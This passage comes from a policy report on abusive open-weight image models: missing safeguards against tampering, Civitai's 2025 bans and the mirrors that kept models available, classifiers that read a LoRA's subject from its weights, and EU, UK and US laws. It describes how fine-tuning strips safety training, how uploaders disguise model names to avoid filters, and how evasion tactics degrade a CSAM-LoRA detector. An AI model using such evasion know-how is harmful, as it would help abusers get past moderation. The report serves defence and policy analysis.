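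The company disclosed less about the previous generation. Casper and colleagues examined the technical report for FLUX.1 Kontext, the only one then available for any FLUX model. The report has one to three sentences on filtering the training data for safety and does not mention training the model to resist tampering or testing its resistance.

An outside experiment suggests that FLUX.1's avoidance of nudity was fragile. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the Pokémon pictures, and their examples show more nudity afterwards. They give a figure only for a harmless feature, artists' signatures, which appeared in 3% of generated pictures before fine-tuning and 25% after, although the training pictures contained none. Black Forest Labs had not published how it made FLUX.1 avoid nudity, so outsiders couldn't tell which safeguard had failed, or whether the model had merely learned to produce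 mostly tidy, conventional pictures.

Casper and colleagues reviewed the documents for 16 prominent open-weight models: ten language or multimodal models and six image or video models that people commonly use for deepfakes. They found no mention of training against tampering. Only OpenAI reported fine-tuning its own model for harmful purposes as a test before release, and that model, gpt-oss, is a language model.

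Kamachee and colleagues looked for protections against NCII in the documents for ten popular families of open-weight video models, including Wan, HunyuanVideo and Stable Video Diffusion. They found no reports of concept removal, resistance to tampering or any other safeguard added after training, and no reports of tests under fine-tuning. Two developers had tested for sexual content. Nvidia described such tests for its Cosmos models, and the developers of CogVideoX mentioned an unspecified procedure in an email, the only reply Kamachee and colleagues received after writing to all ten developers.

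The developers may have used safeguards that they did not report. Kamachee and colleagues read only English-language reports, and several of the developers are based in countries where other languages are more common. A company may also prefer not to describe a safeguard that outsiders could then criticise. But five of the ten models have licences that prohibit NCII, so at least those developers knew about the risk.

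Casper and colleagues suggest that developers may not be using these safeguards, may be using them without saying so, or may lack methods that work well enough. The last explanation is plausible for defences against relearning, since the published ones fail quickly, but it does not explain the absence of tests. Even without a working defence, a developer could fine-tune its own model before release and measure how soon it starts to produce sexual images, at a trivial cost compared with training the model.

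## Civitai's 2025 bans and the models that stayed available

A platform can refuse to host a model even if the developer released it without lasting safeguards. In May 2025, Civitai, the most popular platform for sexual image models, banned every model of a real person. By then users had copied thousands of these models, and many remained available elsewhere.

### What a platform adds to a file

A LoRA is a file of numbers, and someone who finds one on its own may have only its name to indicate what it does. A platform's page for the file shows sample pictures, names the base model it works with and often gives the word that activates it. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), a study of eight platforms, found activating words in 77% of 23,947 listings. Platforms also offer search, and some run the models for visitors, who then don't need a graphics card. Kamachee and colleagues therefore consider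 platforms "principally responsible" for how accessible harmful models are.

In *Perpetuating misogyny with generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinić (2026) studied more than 230,000 models and 40 million images from Civitai. The site reported that people used it to train 446,000 LoRAs in 2024.

Civitai had always prohibited sexual images of real people, but it allowed likeness models and models of sexual acts. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) describes how users downloaded one of each and combined them on their own machines or on rented ones. They then posted the results on pornography sites, Telegram and social media. Civitai's rule covered only what people made and shared on Civitai, so it did little to stop this.

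### April and May 2025

On 23 April 2025 Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes. Models that reproduce a real person's likeness could stay, but the site made them harder to find and stopped users from earning money with them. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* attributes the new rules to pressure from card payment processors.

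The changes did not satisfy Civitai's payment processor, which cut off the site a month later. From 23 May, users could no longer start memberships or buy the site currency used to pay for generating images, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

Civitai banned likeness models that same week. Its *Policy Update* (2025), dated 22 May, announced the removal of all models and images based on real people, famous or private, including innocent ones. Maiberg reports that Civitai also cited the new TAKE IT DOWN Act and the EU's AI Act. But Civitai said in the notice that it had to finish the removals within the week so that talks with "specialist payment partners" could continue. The payment companies therefore probably determined the timing, even if the laws contributed to the decision.

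Payment processors also put pressure on a competitor, Tensor.Art, which "temporarily" restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Payment processors can't delete a model from anyone's computer, but a platform that sells memberships can hardly operate without their services.

A developer's terms of use can put similar pressure on a platform, though they do little to restrain someone who has already downloaded the model. Stability AI prohibited using its models for sexually explicit content from 31 July 2025. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that Stability AI's core models would be removed from the site's image generator on 30 July.

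The likeness ban caused at least some disruption. Maiberg writes that one prolific creator complained in a Telegram channel devoted to sexual deepfakes that the removals "really affect me". Civitai had promised uploaders a short period of access before deletion, but many models seem to have disappeared sooner than users expected. A member of a project to save them said many thousands could not be backed up. These reports come from only a few people, and Maiberg expected the effect to be temporary because the original creators could upload their models to other sites.

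### Copies on Hugging Face

Two months later, more than 5,000 of the likeness models that Civitai had deleted were available on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The article used a list from Wagner and Cetinić, who had recorded at least 50,000 deleted models, so about one in ten had reappeared there. The share that survived anywhere is probably higher, because the count excludes private copies and other sites.

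The uploaders gave the files names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so nobody could find them by searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name. A separate archive site kept the old names and sample pictures and linked each entry to the new copy stored on Hugging Face. The archive thus replaced the search and previews that Civitai used to offer.

Hugging Face's rules prohibited sexual content made without explicit consent but did not explicitly forbid likeness models. The great majority of the copied models depicted female celebrities, though two depicted Vladimir Putin. One argument for allowing likeness models is that they can be used for satire, but a satirist has little reason to hide whom a model portrays.

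Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the company's executives had written in Teen Vogue that responsibility for deepfake pornography "lies with society as a whole". When Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of models, the company removed some of them, but it left up a video model that referred to an actress at age 15 and did not ban the most prolific uploaders. Kamachee and colleagues report that some models stayed up for nearly five months despite several requests to remove them.

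### Image editors that run in the browser

Hugging Face also hosts Spaces, small apps that let visitors use a model in their browser. The European nonprofit AI Forensics tested nine of the most popular image-editing Spaces for *Unmoderated by Design* (2026). Researchers gave each one an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and asked it in plain words to undress her, and seven of the nine did. WIRED reported on the tests on 28 July 2026.

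Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* describes a second test, in which the researchers set up their own image editor, which recorded requests but never produced a picture. It received 1,081 submissions within a week, and 73% of them were sexual, although nothing about the app suggested adult use. The percentage is a share of submissions, so a few persistent visitors could have raised it, and people turned away by other editors may have been more likely to try a new one. Even so, nearly 800 sexual requests in a week is a lot for an unknown app.

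AI Forensics showed its findings to Hugging Face before publication and acknowledges that the company's moderation may have changed since the tests. On 30 July Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face asking what, if anything, it was doing to protect women and children. A few days later AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically checks whether a Space can produce NCII.

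Hugging Face can test a Space, add a filter to it or shut it down, much as the operator of a closed model can. Determined visitors could still download a similar model, but they would then need the hardware and skill to run it, which they don't need when using the Space.

### What the eight-platform study counted

Wang and colleagues searched eight platforms for models advertised for purposes that at least one major platform prohibits or restricts. They searched with 99 keywords taken from the platforms' own rules, then used a language model to classify the results based on titles, tags, descriptions and sample pictures. One listing can fall into several categories. The 23,947 listings cover the period up to 31 May 2026.

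| What the listing advertised | Listings | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content of any kind | about 18,100 | 75.7% |
| Copyrighted characters and other intellectual property | 9,065 | 37.9% |
| Realistic sexual content | 5,934 | 24.8% |
| Minors in sexual contexts | 1,105 | 4.6% |
| The likeness of a real person | 935 | 3.9% |

Most of these listings therefore have no evident connection to the abuse of real people. The most common base model is made for illustration, so many of the listings about minors may involve drawn characters, but the study does not separate these from realistic ones.

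The figure of 935 likeness models is surely much too low. A LoRA named after an actress may contain none of the 99 keywords, and the copies called "Test model" certainly don't. Wang and colleagues also checked the language model's labels against 500 hand-labelled models and found that its typical errors included missing the names of real people. Overall, about 88% of the harmful labels it assigned were correct. The study also leaves out video models and models that only edit photographs, so it misses much of what nudification services use.

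### How much survived

Wang and colleagues report that 40.76% of the listings were mirrors, meaning that one platform had copied or linked to a model from another. Of these 9,760 mirrors, 8,318 are on a single archive site, where every listing is a mirror by design. On the other seven platforms, only 1,442 of 15,629 listings, or about 9%, were mirrors. The study also counts an original and its copy as two listings, so the 40.76% is a poor measure of how likely a given model is to have been copied.

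The paper's abstract also states that the archive kept 11.99% of the models accessible after a ban. In the detailed results, this is 997 of the archive's 8,318 listings, all of them from Civitai. Those 997 make up about 4% of all listings in the study. Neither percentage is the share of banned models that stayed available, because calculating that would require a count of everything the platforms had banned.

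The archive grew abruptly on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai's first new rules. Someone had evidently copied models there in case Civitai deleted the originals. Uploading to Civitai hardly slowed, as users added 451 of the models in the study in April and 446 in May, so "mass copying" would be more accurate than Wang and colleagues' term, mass migration.

The 4chan study gives a better idea of what people who make sexual deepfakes can still get. Cui and colleagues found that board users shared 1,451 explicitly sexual models in early 2026, 98.7% of them through one archive. Of the models shared through the archive, roughly 900 (63.0%) had been deleted from their original platform at least once. Uploaders may have deleted some of these themselves. The percentage would be lower for sexual models in general, because people have more reason to link to an archive when the original is gone.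 But most deletions had not made the model unavailable to this community.

Cui and colleagues conclude that platforms should concentrate on stopping harmful models before they are published. This makes sense for models that many people want, since one copy is enough to keep such a model in circulation. But people may not bother to archive a likeness model of somebody's classmate, so prompt deletion could work much better for these models, provided the victim or the platform learns that the model exists.

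The archive depends on other companies. About a quarter of its listings pointed to files on Hugging Face, in 942 collections belonging to only 424 accounts. A third of the collections held more than 100 model files each. Hugging Face could remove many copies at once by closing these accounts, but the archive often lists more than one source for a model, and users could upload the files again.

### Names, descriptions and fingerprints

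The simplest check before publication is to search each upload's name and description for forbidden words. This catches people who advertise openly, but some creators disguise the words. Wang and colleagues read through the names and found 66 models with a disguised sensitive word, for example one with digits in place of letters.

Four creators had added long strings of politically sensitive Chinese phrases to the descriptions of 12 models, hoping that filters on strictly moderated platforms would delete any stolen copies.

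A word filter can also flag far too many models. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for seven terms they associate with abusive models and found more than 29,000 results. One of the terms was "realistic", which people making landscapes or portraits might also use, and they acknowledge that such a word in a model's name isn't clear evidence of its purpose.

Many files come with little description. Four fifths of the Hugging Face collections behind the archive had an empty description or none. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) examined 63,288 LoRAs from a large platform. About a fifth contained a detailed record of their training. Another 45% came from software that records little more than the base model, the length of training and one trigger word.

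Platforms could also compare digital fingerprints. Civitai computes a fingerprint for each file, and Wagner and Cetinić's list of deleted models included these fingerprints, so another platform could check its uploads against such a list. Wang and colleagues recommend that platforms share fingerprints of banned models. The method would have caught exact copies under any name, but it can't detect new models or altered files.

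A platform could test a model by generating images and looking at them, but doing so could itself be a crime if the model may produce CSAM.

### Reading a LoRA's subject from its weights

Africa and colleagues, who work mainly at the UK government's AI Security Institute, avoid that problem by examining the numbers in the LoRA without running it. As described earlier, a LoRA adds the product of two thin blocks to each block of weights that it changes. In the simplest case, this addition has the form

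ΔW = γ · w · aᵀ

and its effect on an input x is

ΔW x = γ · (a · x) · w

The list of numbers a determines which inputs the LoRA responds to, such as its activating word. When it responds, the LoRA adds the list w to the network's signals, scaled by the input's match with a and by the strength γ. Suppose a is (1, 0), w is (3, 4) and γ is 1. The input (2, 5) then produces 2 × (3, 4) = (6, 8). Raising γ to 10 gives (60, 80), which is ten times as large but points in the same direction. A different activating word changes a but not the direction of w.

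Real LoRAs are more complicated, but a standard calculation called singular value decomposition breaks any block of numbers into a sum of such terms, ordered by strength. The method takes the output direction of the strongest term in each layer that connects the prompt to the picture. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, this gives 16 directions, or 12,480 numbers in total. A simple classifier then learns which patterns in these numbers go with which subjects. The calculation needs no graphics card, so a platform could practically run it on every upload.

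The researchers trained 300 LoRAs on synthetic faces of adults, youths or children, with varied training settings, and tested whether the classifier could tell which group each LoRA had learned. They did not use any abusive models. The classifier's AUROC was 0.993, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUROC here is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random LoRA from the right group than to one from the other groups, averaged over the three groups. Separate classifiers for SDXL and a version of FLUX.1 scored 0.987 and 0.978.

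Africa and colleagues also tried to fool the classifier. Storing the LoRA at lower precision or changing its overall strength made almost no difference, and adding random noise as large as the weights themselves lowered the score only to about 0.98. The classifier did worse on 60 LoRAs that showed a person's age only in response to a hidden trigger word, scoring 0.83 overall but still 0.96 for children. Two other evasion methods were moderately effective, and the researchers withheld the details.

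Mixed training data could be a more ordinary problem. The researchers also trained LoRAs on images of adults and children in varying proportions. The classifier's estimate for "child" passed 50% only when about 55% of the images showed children. The classifier might miss a LoRA trained on a smaller share unless the platform lowered the threshold, which would cause more false alarms.

### Errors at a platform's scale

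Africa and colleagues tested for false alarms by running the age classifier on 627 LoRAs of birds, landscapes, textures and other unrelated subjects. Its confidence should have been low for all of them, and it never exceeded 70% for any age group.

Zero errors in 627 trials still leave room for a small error rate. The highest rate p that is compatible with this result at the usual 95% level satisfies

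(1 − p)⁶²⁷ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 0.48%. If a platform received 446,000 LoRAs in a year, the number that people trained with Civitai in 2024, that rate would produce about 2,100 false alarms, or six a day. Moderators could handle that many, and the true rate may be much lower.

But most of the alarms could still be false, because models made for CSAM are presumably a tiny share of uploads. Suppose 50 of the 446,000 uploads were such models and the classifier found 45. With 2,100 false alarms, only about one alarm in 48 would be correct. If the error rate were a tenth as high, about one in six would be. Amazon retracted a million reports to NCMEC after passing on such alarms before anyone had reviewed them.

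The classifier is likely to make more mistakes on LoRAs of adults than on LoRAs of birds. Its high AUROC suggests that it usually distinguishes adults from children, but Africa and colleagues do not report how many adult LoRAs it would wrongly flag at a given threshold. They also ran it on 100 other LoRAs of people, which had no age labels, and it classified none of them with confidence. This is reassuring about false alarms, but the classifier's confidence might be just as low for a LoRA of a real child made from a different kind of photograph.

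Even a correct alarm shows only that a LoRA has learned to draw children, and an illustrator of children's books might upload such a LoRA for good reasons. The experiment did not test whether the method can recognise a combination of children and sexual content. Civitai bans depictions of all real people, so a realistic LoRA of a child would usually break its rules anyway. But the age classifier can't tell a real child from an invented one, and it would not help with NCII of adults.

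Combining this check with others could reduce the errors. An earlier method feeds random noise through the model and examines its internal signals without producing a finished picture. It scored 0.967 on the age test. On a broader test with seven kinds of subject, the two methods together did better than either alone, scoring up to 0.995. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes combining four such techniques but leaves controlled experiments to future work.

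Moderators who receive an alarm about a model can't safely generate pictures to check it. They could instead look at the uploader's other models and hold the file back until the uploader explains what it was trained on. This would delay an honest illustrator somewhat, but it would force an offender to lie to the platform or publish the model elsewhere.

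## Laws that require safeguards in image models or forbid the tools

Laws can cover more than any one hosting platform's rules, and several legislatures have recently begun to regulate the tools as well as the images. These laws differ mostly in whether they bind the person who makes or shares an image, the service that generates it, the platform that hosts the model, or the model's developer. Only laws that bind the developer create a legal reason to build guardrails into the weights.

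### Making and sharing an image

*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine et al., 2026) compares the law of England and Wales with that of the United States. In England and Wales, it is a crime to make, possess or share photorealistic CSAM, even if the child is invented, and a separate offence covers drawings and cartoons. Sharing an intimate image of an adult without consent is also a crime, and a 2025 law extended this to creating one, even if the creator never shows it to anyone.

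US federal law is narrower. The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish NCII but not to create or possess it, though some states go further. Synthetic CSAM is illegal under federal law if it shows an identifiable child or is obscene. This limit comes from *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), in which the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects other wholly synthetic images as speech.

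Offences of this kind have little effect on private use, because police usually need a shared image or a seized device. A new EU rule may help a little with tracing. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, notes that since 2 December 2026 even generative systems on the market before August must mark their output in a machine-readable format. Such a mark could show which model produced a picture, and so help police distinguish its maker from someone who downloaded it. But Mai and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether marks survive fine-tuning.

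### Services and hosting platforms

The TAKE IT DOWN Act also requires platforms to remove NCII and CSAM within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. This duty concerns images, so a platform that deletes a picture on time can apparently keep hosting the LoRA that produced it.

Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms and search services to take proportionate measures against illegal content and to remove it once they know about it. The regulator, Ofcom, treats data that someone can convert into a photograph as equivalent to the photograph. If such data included a model's weights, the existing offences for images could apply to models directly. Mai and colleagues explain that this is doubtful because weights contain a learned function rather than a particular picture, as a zip file does. In one experiment, researchers recovered only 109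 near-copies from 350,000 of the most duplicated training pictures, about one in 3,200. A LoRA trained repeatedly on 20 photographs may well retain a larger share of them, but few researchers have studied this.

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines. It could therefore apply to Grok, which was part of X, and the European Commission opened an investigation in January 2026. Standalone nudification apps may fall outside the act, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain*.

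Minnesota's HF 1606 closes that gap within the state. Anyone who owns or controls a website, program or service may not let users nudify images of an identifiable person, nudify images for them, or advertise nudification, whatever the service's intended purpose. The law exempts services that require "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill". In effect, it forbids tools that remove the need for skill. This is a sensible limit, because one-click services reach people who would never learn to edit pictures. But software that needs skill today may need none in a year, and a developer who has published a model's weights arguably no longer controls the copies.

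### What the EU ban covers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, bans nudification systems. It forbids placing on the market, putting into service or using AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activities, without their "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The ban also covers CSAM, as defined in an existing EU directive.

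A provider, meaning whoever supplies the system, breaks the ban in either of these cases:

- Producing the forbidden material is the system's intended purpose.
- The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse.

The second case extends the ban to general image systems. Mai and colleagues cite an audit of 155 face-swap services, 70% of which put a face on a nude picture when asked. Since face-swapping has many harmless uses, it would be hard to prove that all of these services exist for abuse. Under the EU ban, a regulator can ask about their safeguards instead.

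The narrow definition of intimate parts includes genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, but the European Union explicitly excluded realistic pictures of partly nude people that show none of these. Many of the bikini pictures that Grok made in January would therefore be legal under the ban. The timing still suggests that the Grok episode led to the ban. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban, and the Council, which represents the member states, introduced it in March 2026.

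The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, Jarovsky explains, it is whichever is lower. A nudification service with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks at most €140,000, and only if a regulator can find its owner.

One day after the EU ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December. One day is too short for a fair test, but enforcement was already a concern. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament complained in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper framework for enforcing the ban. The Commission is also questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how the apps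 reach users, according to Stanciuc's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026). Pressing these companies may achieve more than fines, since the app stores removed many such apps in 2026 when watchdogs pointed them out.

### How the ban treats open-weight models

The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its rules, but not from its prohibitions, so developers cannot avoid the ban by publishing a model's weights. It is less clear when a model counts as a "system". The Act treats a model as one component of a system, which also needs other parts, such as a user interface. A release that includes software for running the model therefore looks more like a system than a bare file of weights does. Legislators evidently expected the ban to apply to some open releases, because they mention such releases in the recitals, the explanatory part of the regulation.

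Much depends on what counts as "significant technical modification", which the regulation does not define. Switching off a separate output filter takes almost no effort, so a developer who relies only on such a filter is probably in breach. Training a model on thousands of sexual images is more likely to count as significant. A finished LoRA falls somewhere between, because using it takes almost no effort but someone else had to train it. The Commission may settle the question in guidelines. It is taking comments on a draft until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

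The recitals list possible safeguards, including data cleaning, refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, and abuse detection. The developer of an open-weight model can rely mainly on the first two and on related changes to the weights. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden material. The state of the art in resisting retraining is poor. However, the ban seems to hold the developer responsible only for misuse that needs no significant modification of the model. If retraining counts as significant, a developer can comply by making the model safe as released, even though others can still retrain it to remove the safeguards.

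After release, a provider has to correct misuse that people observe or report. The European Union limits this duty to measures that are reasonable for the system, "including its release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)". Presumably, a developer does not have to recall a file if it has no way to do so. The developer could still fix the next version and ask platforms to take down the old one.

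People who modify a model can become providers themselves, but sharing a LoRA does not always make someone a provider. Under the AI Act, a person supplies a system to the market only if they do so as part of a commercial activity, though the system itself can be free. A freelancer who sells nudification models fits this definition, while a hobbyist who posts one for strangers may not. The Act also excludes personal, non-professional use from its definition of a deployer, the person who uses a system. The ban therefore probably does not apply to someone who makes pictures of a classmate at home, whose conduct would instead be a matter for national criminal law.

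The Commission has a clearer test for modifiers under a different set of duties, which concern general-purpose AI models. These include text-to-image models trained with more than 10²³ computing operations, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025). A modifier may take on a provider's duties if the changes use more than a third of the original training computation, as CADE Project's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains. Even for the smallest model that qualifies, this would be

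10²³ / 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²² operations

A graphics card that performs 100 trillion operations a second would need more than ten years to reach the computing threshold for these duties. Training a LoRA can take 15 minutes, so the duties will almost never apply to the person who trains one. The nudification ban has no such threshold, so a company that sells an undressing app is liable however little computing it used.

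### Laws against tools made for abuse

In England and Wales, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to create, possess or distribute a "CSA image generator". Mai and colleagues write that this covers programs and services produced in order to create CSAM, not those merely capable of it. The Act also created offences for tools that make NCII, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on them. In November 2026 there were no prosecutions to show how courts would apply either set of offences. A 2015 law already makes it a crime to possess a manual for creating CSAM, but there is no equivalent for NCII manuals.

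Two US states have similar laws. Texas forbids developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing CSAM or NCII. The word "sole" weakens the ban considerably, because a seller can add a harmless function and point to it in court. Tennessee's law covers anyone who knowingly makes, distributes or possesses a tool designed for creating CSAM. According to INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), EU legislators provisionally agreed in June 2026 on criminal rules for AI systems specifically designed or adapted to produce CSAM, but the rules still need formal adoption.

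Laws of this kind do not restrict the developers of general models and target the people most clearly at fault. The main difficulty is proving what somebody wanted a model for. An advertisement, a filename or saved prompts can be evidence of this, but a seized computer may contain none of them. Offenders can also combine parts that are harmless on their own. If a man has a general editing model and a LoRA of his neighbour, neither file is obviously a tool for making NCII.

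Arkansas's Act 827 of 2025 allows suits against developers who lack "reasonable safeguards". That standard resembles the second part of the EU's test, but courts, rather than a regulator, enforce it after someone sues.

### Why developers cannot lawfully test for CSAM

To comply with a law that requires effective safeguards, a developer must be able to find out whether they work. For CSAM, the obvious test is to try to make the model produce it, but in most places a successful attempt is a crime.

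According to Kale and colleagues, child-protection hotlines in the United States may hold CSAM and use it to train detection software, but they may not generate it. Only law enforcement may generate it, and police forces may lack the money or expertise to test image models. US law has no exemption for research. Developers therefore test with harmless substitutes, such as the child with glasses in the filtering experiment, or don't test for CSAM at all.

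In England and Wales, section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act allows the government to authorise organisations to test whether an AI system can produce CSAM or NCII. The section is in force, but Mai and colleagues report that the scheme is not yet operational. Once it is, authorised testers could also check whether tests with substitutes predict results with real CSAM, which nobody has been able to establish. The answer might help far more developers than the scheme could serve directly.

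In the EU, whether a developer may test a model by trying to generate CSAM depends on national law. The ban does not apply to CSAM where national law recognises a "without right" defence, and the recitals mention compliance testing as one use of that defence. But the regulation does not require member states to offer it to developers. In a country without one, a company has to "demonstrably" prevent an output that it may not try to produce. It can check separately whether its model draws nude adults and whether it draws children, and treat a model that does both as unsafe. This is lawful and inexpensive, but it can't measure how well a safeguard stops the model from combining the two.

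Testing for NCII is much easier. The tester can use a consenting volunteer or, as AI Forensics did with image editors on Hugging Face, a picture of a person who does not exist.

### One model under five laws

Suppose a company releases an open-weight model after filtering sexual images out of its training data. A stranger fine-tunes it to produce nudity and posts the new version on a hosting platform. Someone else then downloads it and makes a sexual picture of an adult colleague. The likely results, in the absence of court rulings, are as follows:

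| Law | The company | The stranger | The person who makes the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban | Probably not liable, if its filtering was adequate and fine-tuning counts as significant modification | Liable if he supplies the model commercially and it is meant for NCII or lacks safeguards | Probably not liable for private use; national criminal law may apply |
| England and Wales | Not liable, since it did not intend abuse | Liable if he made the model to produce NCII | Liable, even if he keeps the picture to himself |
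| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Not liable | Not liable for the model | Liable only if he publishes the picture |
| Texas | Not liable | Liable if NCII was his sole intent | Depends on other laws |
| Arkansas Act 827 | Open to a suit over whether filtering was a reasonable safeguard | Possibly open to a suit, if he counts as a developer | Depends on other laws |

The stranger's purpose matters most. If he wanted ordinary pornography of invented adults, as many makers of sexual models do, he has probably committed no offence in England or Texas. The company's main risk comes from the EU and Arkansas, because only their laws address what safeguards it built in.

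The platform's legal position is the least certain. It must remove the picture if someone posts it there, but the model file is harder to classify. In England and Wales, distributing a tool made for abuse is an offence, so a platform that knowingly hosted such a file would be taking a legal risk.

If the picture showed a child, the person who made it would also be breaking US federal law, provided the child was identifiable or the picture was obscene. The company's legal position would hardly change.

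### Free expression and small developers

Laws against image tools can also restrict lawful pictures. In *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), the German digital-rights organisation AlgorithmWatch demanded that any EU ban leave room for nude images that show no real person or whose subject has consented. The final text does this by covering depictions of adults only if they are realistic, identifiable and without consent, which excludes most erotic art and nearly all cartoons.

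The safeguards may still block more than the law forbids. Developers cannot build a filter into the weights that detects whether the person in a photograph has consented, so cautious ones will remove nudity altogether. American obscenity law is even harder to build into a model, because it depends on community standards and on whether a work has serious artistic value. The safeguards would burden artists and makers of lawful pornography, although both they and offenders can fine-tune a model to restore what they need.

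In the United States, the 2002 ruling would probably prevent a ban on every tool that can draw an invented child in a sexual scene. Defenders of such a ban could argue that today's models learn from photographs of real children, and that Stable Diffusion's training data included links to images of real abuse. No court appears to have decided whether this changes the constitutional position.

AlgorithmWatch also objected to holding a provider liable for "every conceivable use of its product", since users share ways around safeguards. It wanted the law to target systems without reasonable safeguards, which is close to what the EU adopted. The lower cap on fines reduces the risk for small developers, but they still have to work out what is reasonable without final guidelines and perhaps without a lawful way to test for CSAM. Anyone who can afford to train an image model from scratch can also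 afford to filter the training data with existing classifiers and test the model for adult nudity. The burden is harder to justify for a freelancer who sells a LoRA of a cartoon character and doesn't know what the base model can do.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil-liberties groups, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators rushed the ban and bypassed the AI Act's procedure for reviewing its prohibitions. The complaint has some merit, because the ban took effect before anyone had settled what a "significant technical modification" is. A slower process might have produced a clearer rule, but it would have left the EU without a specific ban on these systems for longer.

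## Whether a barrier that some people can cross still reduces harm

The EU's nudification ban accepts safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden images, even if they don't prevent every one. This assumes that a partial barrier is worth having, but there is a serious argument that it isn't for open-weight models.

### The argument from models already released

The argument has three premises:

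- Capable models without safeguards already exist in countless copies that nobody can recall.
- A determined user can undo the safeguards in any new model.
- Safeguards make a model worse for people who use it lawfully.

The sceptic concludes that safeguards have drawbacks and prevent little harm. Kamachee and colleagues reject this conclusion and call the reasoning behind it the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. They describe it as the claim that one company's precautions lose their value when another company takes none.

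The first premise is sound. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes technical fixes for the misuse of models already in circulation as "hard or impossible". Models become outdated only slowly. Stable Diffusion, first released in 2022, still accounted for about two fifths of the AI-generated images on the 4chan board in early 2026. The second premise also holds for now, since published defences fail after minutes or hours of retraining.

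Even then, the conclusion follows only if the people who would misuse a model are determined, or can get what they want from someone who is.

The second and third premises are also in tension, because if an offender can easily undo a safeguard, an artist can too. Safeguards could still burden artists more, either because artists are less willing to do the work of undoing them or because the safeguards cause damage that is hard to repair. The strict filter for Stable Diffusion 2.0, for example, made the model worse at drawing people in general.

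### Teenagers, casual users and defaults

Kamachee and colleagues reply that many perpetrators are not determined. They write that a "substantial fraction" are teenagers and that having to make even a modest effort deters casual users. They give no percentage, but the claim is plausible.

When a teenager uploads a classmate's photograph to a nudification service, the operator runs the model and has to remove its safeguards only once for all customers. The teenager's lack of technical skill is therefore a good reason to remove such services from app stores and search results, but a weaker reason to build safeguards into the weights. Safeguards in the weights mainly hinder people who can run a downloaded model but would not retrain it, and those people may find a version that someone else has retrained.

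Kamachee and colleagues also argue that the first widely available tools set the expectations and norms of the communities around them. They cite the LAION-5B dataset, which was widely used before LAION removed the known links to CSAM. Models trained on the original dataset are still in common use. This is good evidence that early carelessness has lasting effects, but it also supports the sceptic, because the early choices for image models were made in 2022. When Stable Diffusion 2.0 set a safer default a few months later, most users ignored it.

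Two of their other points hold even if a safeguard can't stop determined users. A safeguard can reduce the number of sexual images that a model produces by accident. It can also make deliberate abuse easier to identify under the law, because retraining a model to restore nudity is hard to explain as an accident. Retraining alone proves little about abuse, since makers of lawful pornography do it too.

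### Evidence from online piracy

Like open-weight models, pirated films and books are easy to copy and impossible to recall, and researchers have measured the effect of making them harder to find. Kamachee and colleagues write that removing pirate links from search results raises legal sales by 11% to 14%, citing a 2023 Hudson Institute memo by Michael Smith, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The memo's figure is "more than 14 percent", and it applies to e-books.

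That number comes from *Can Private Copyright Protection Be Effective?* (Reimers, 2016), which compared book sales before and after a company began searching for and removing pirated copies. Most of the gain came from preventing casual infringement, not professional piracy, which fits Kamachee and colleagues' argument well.

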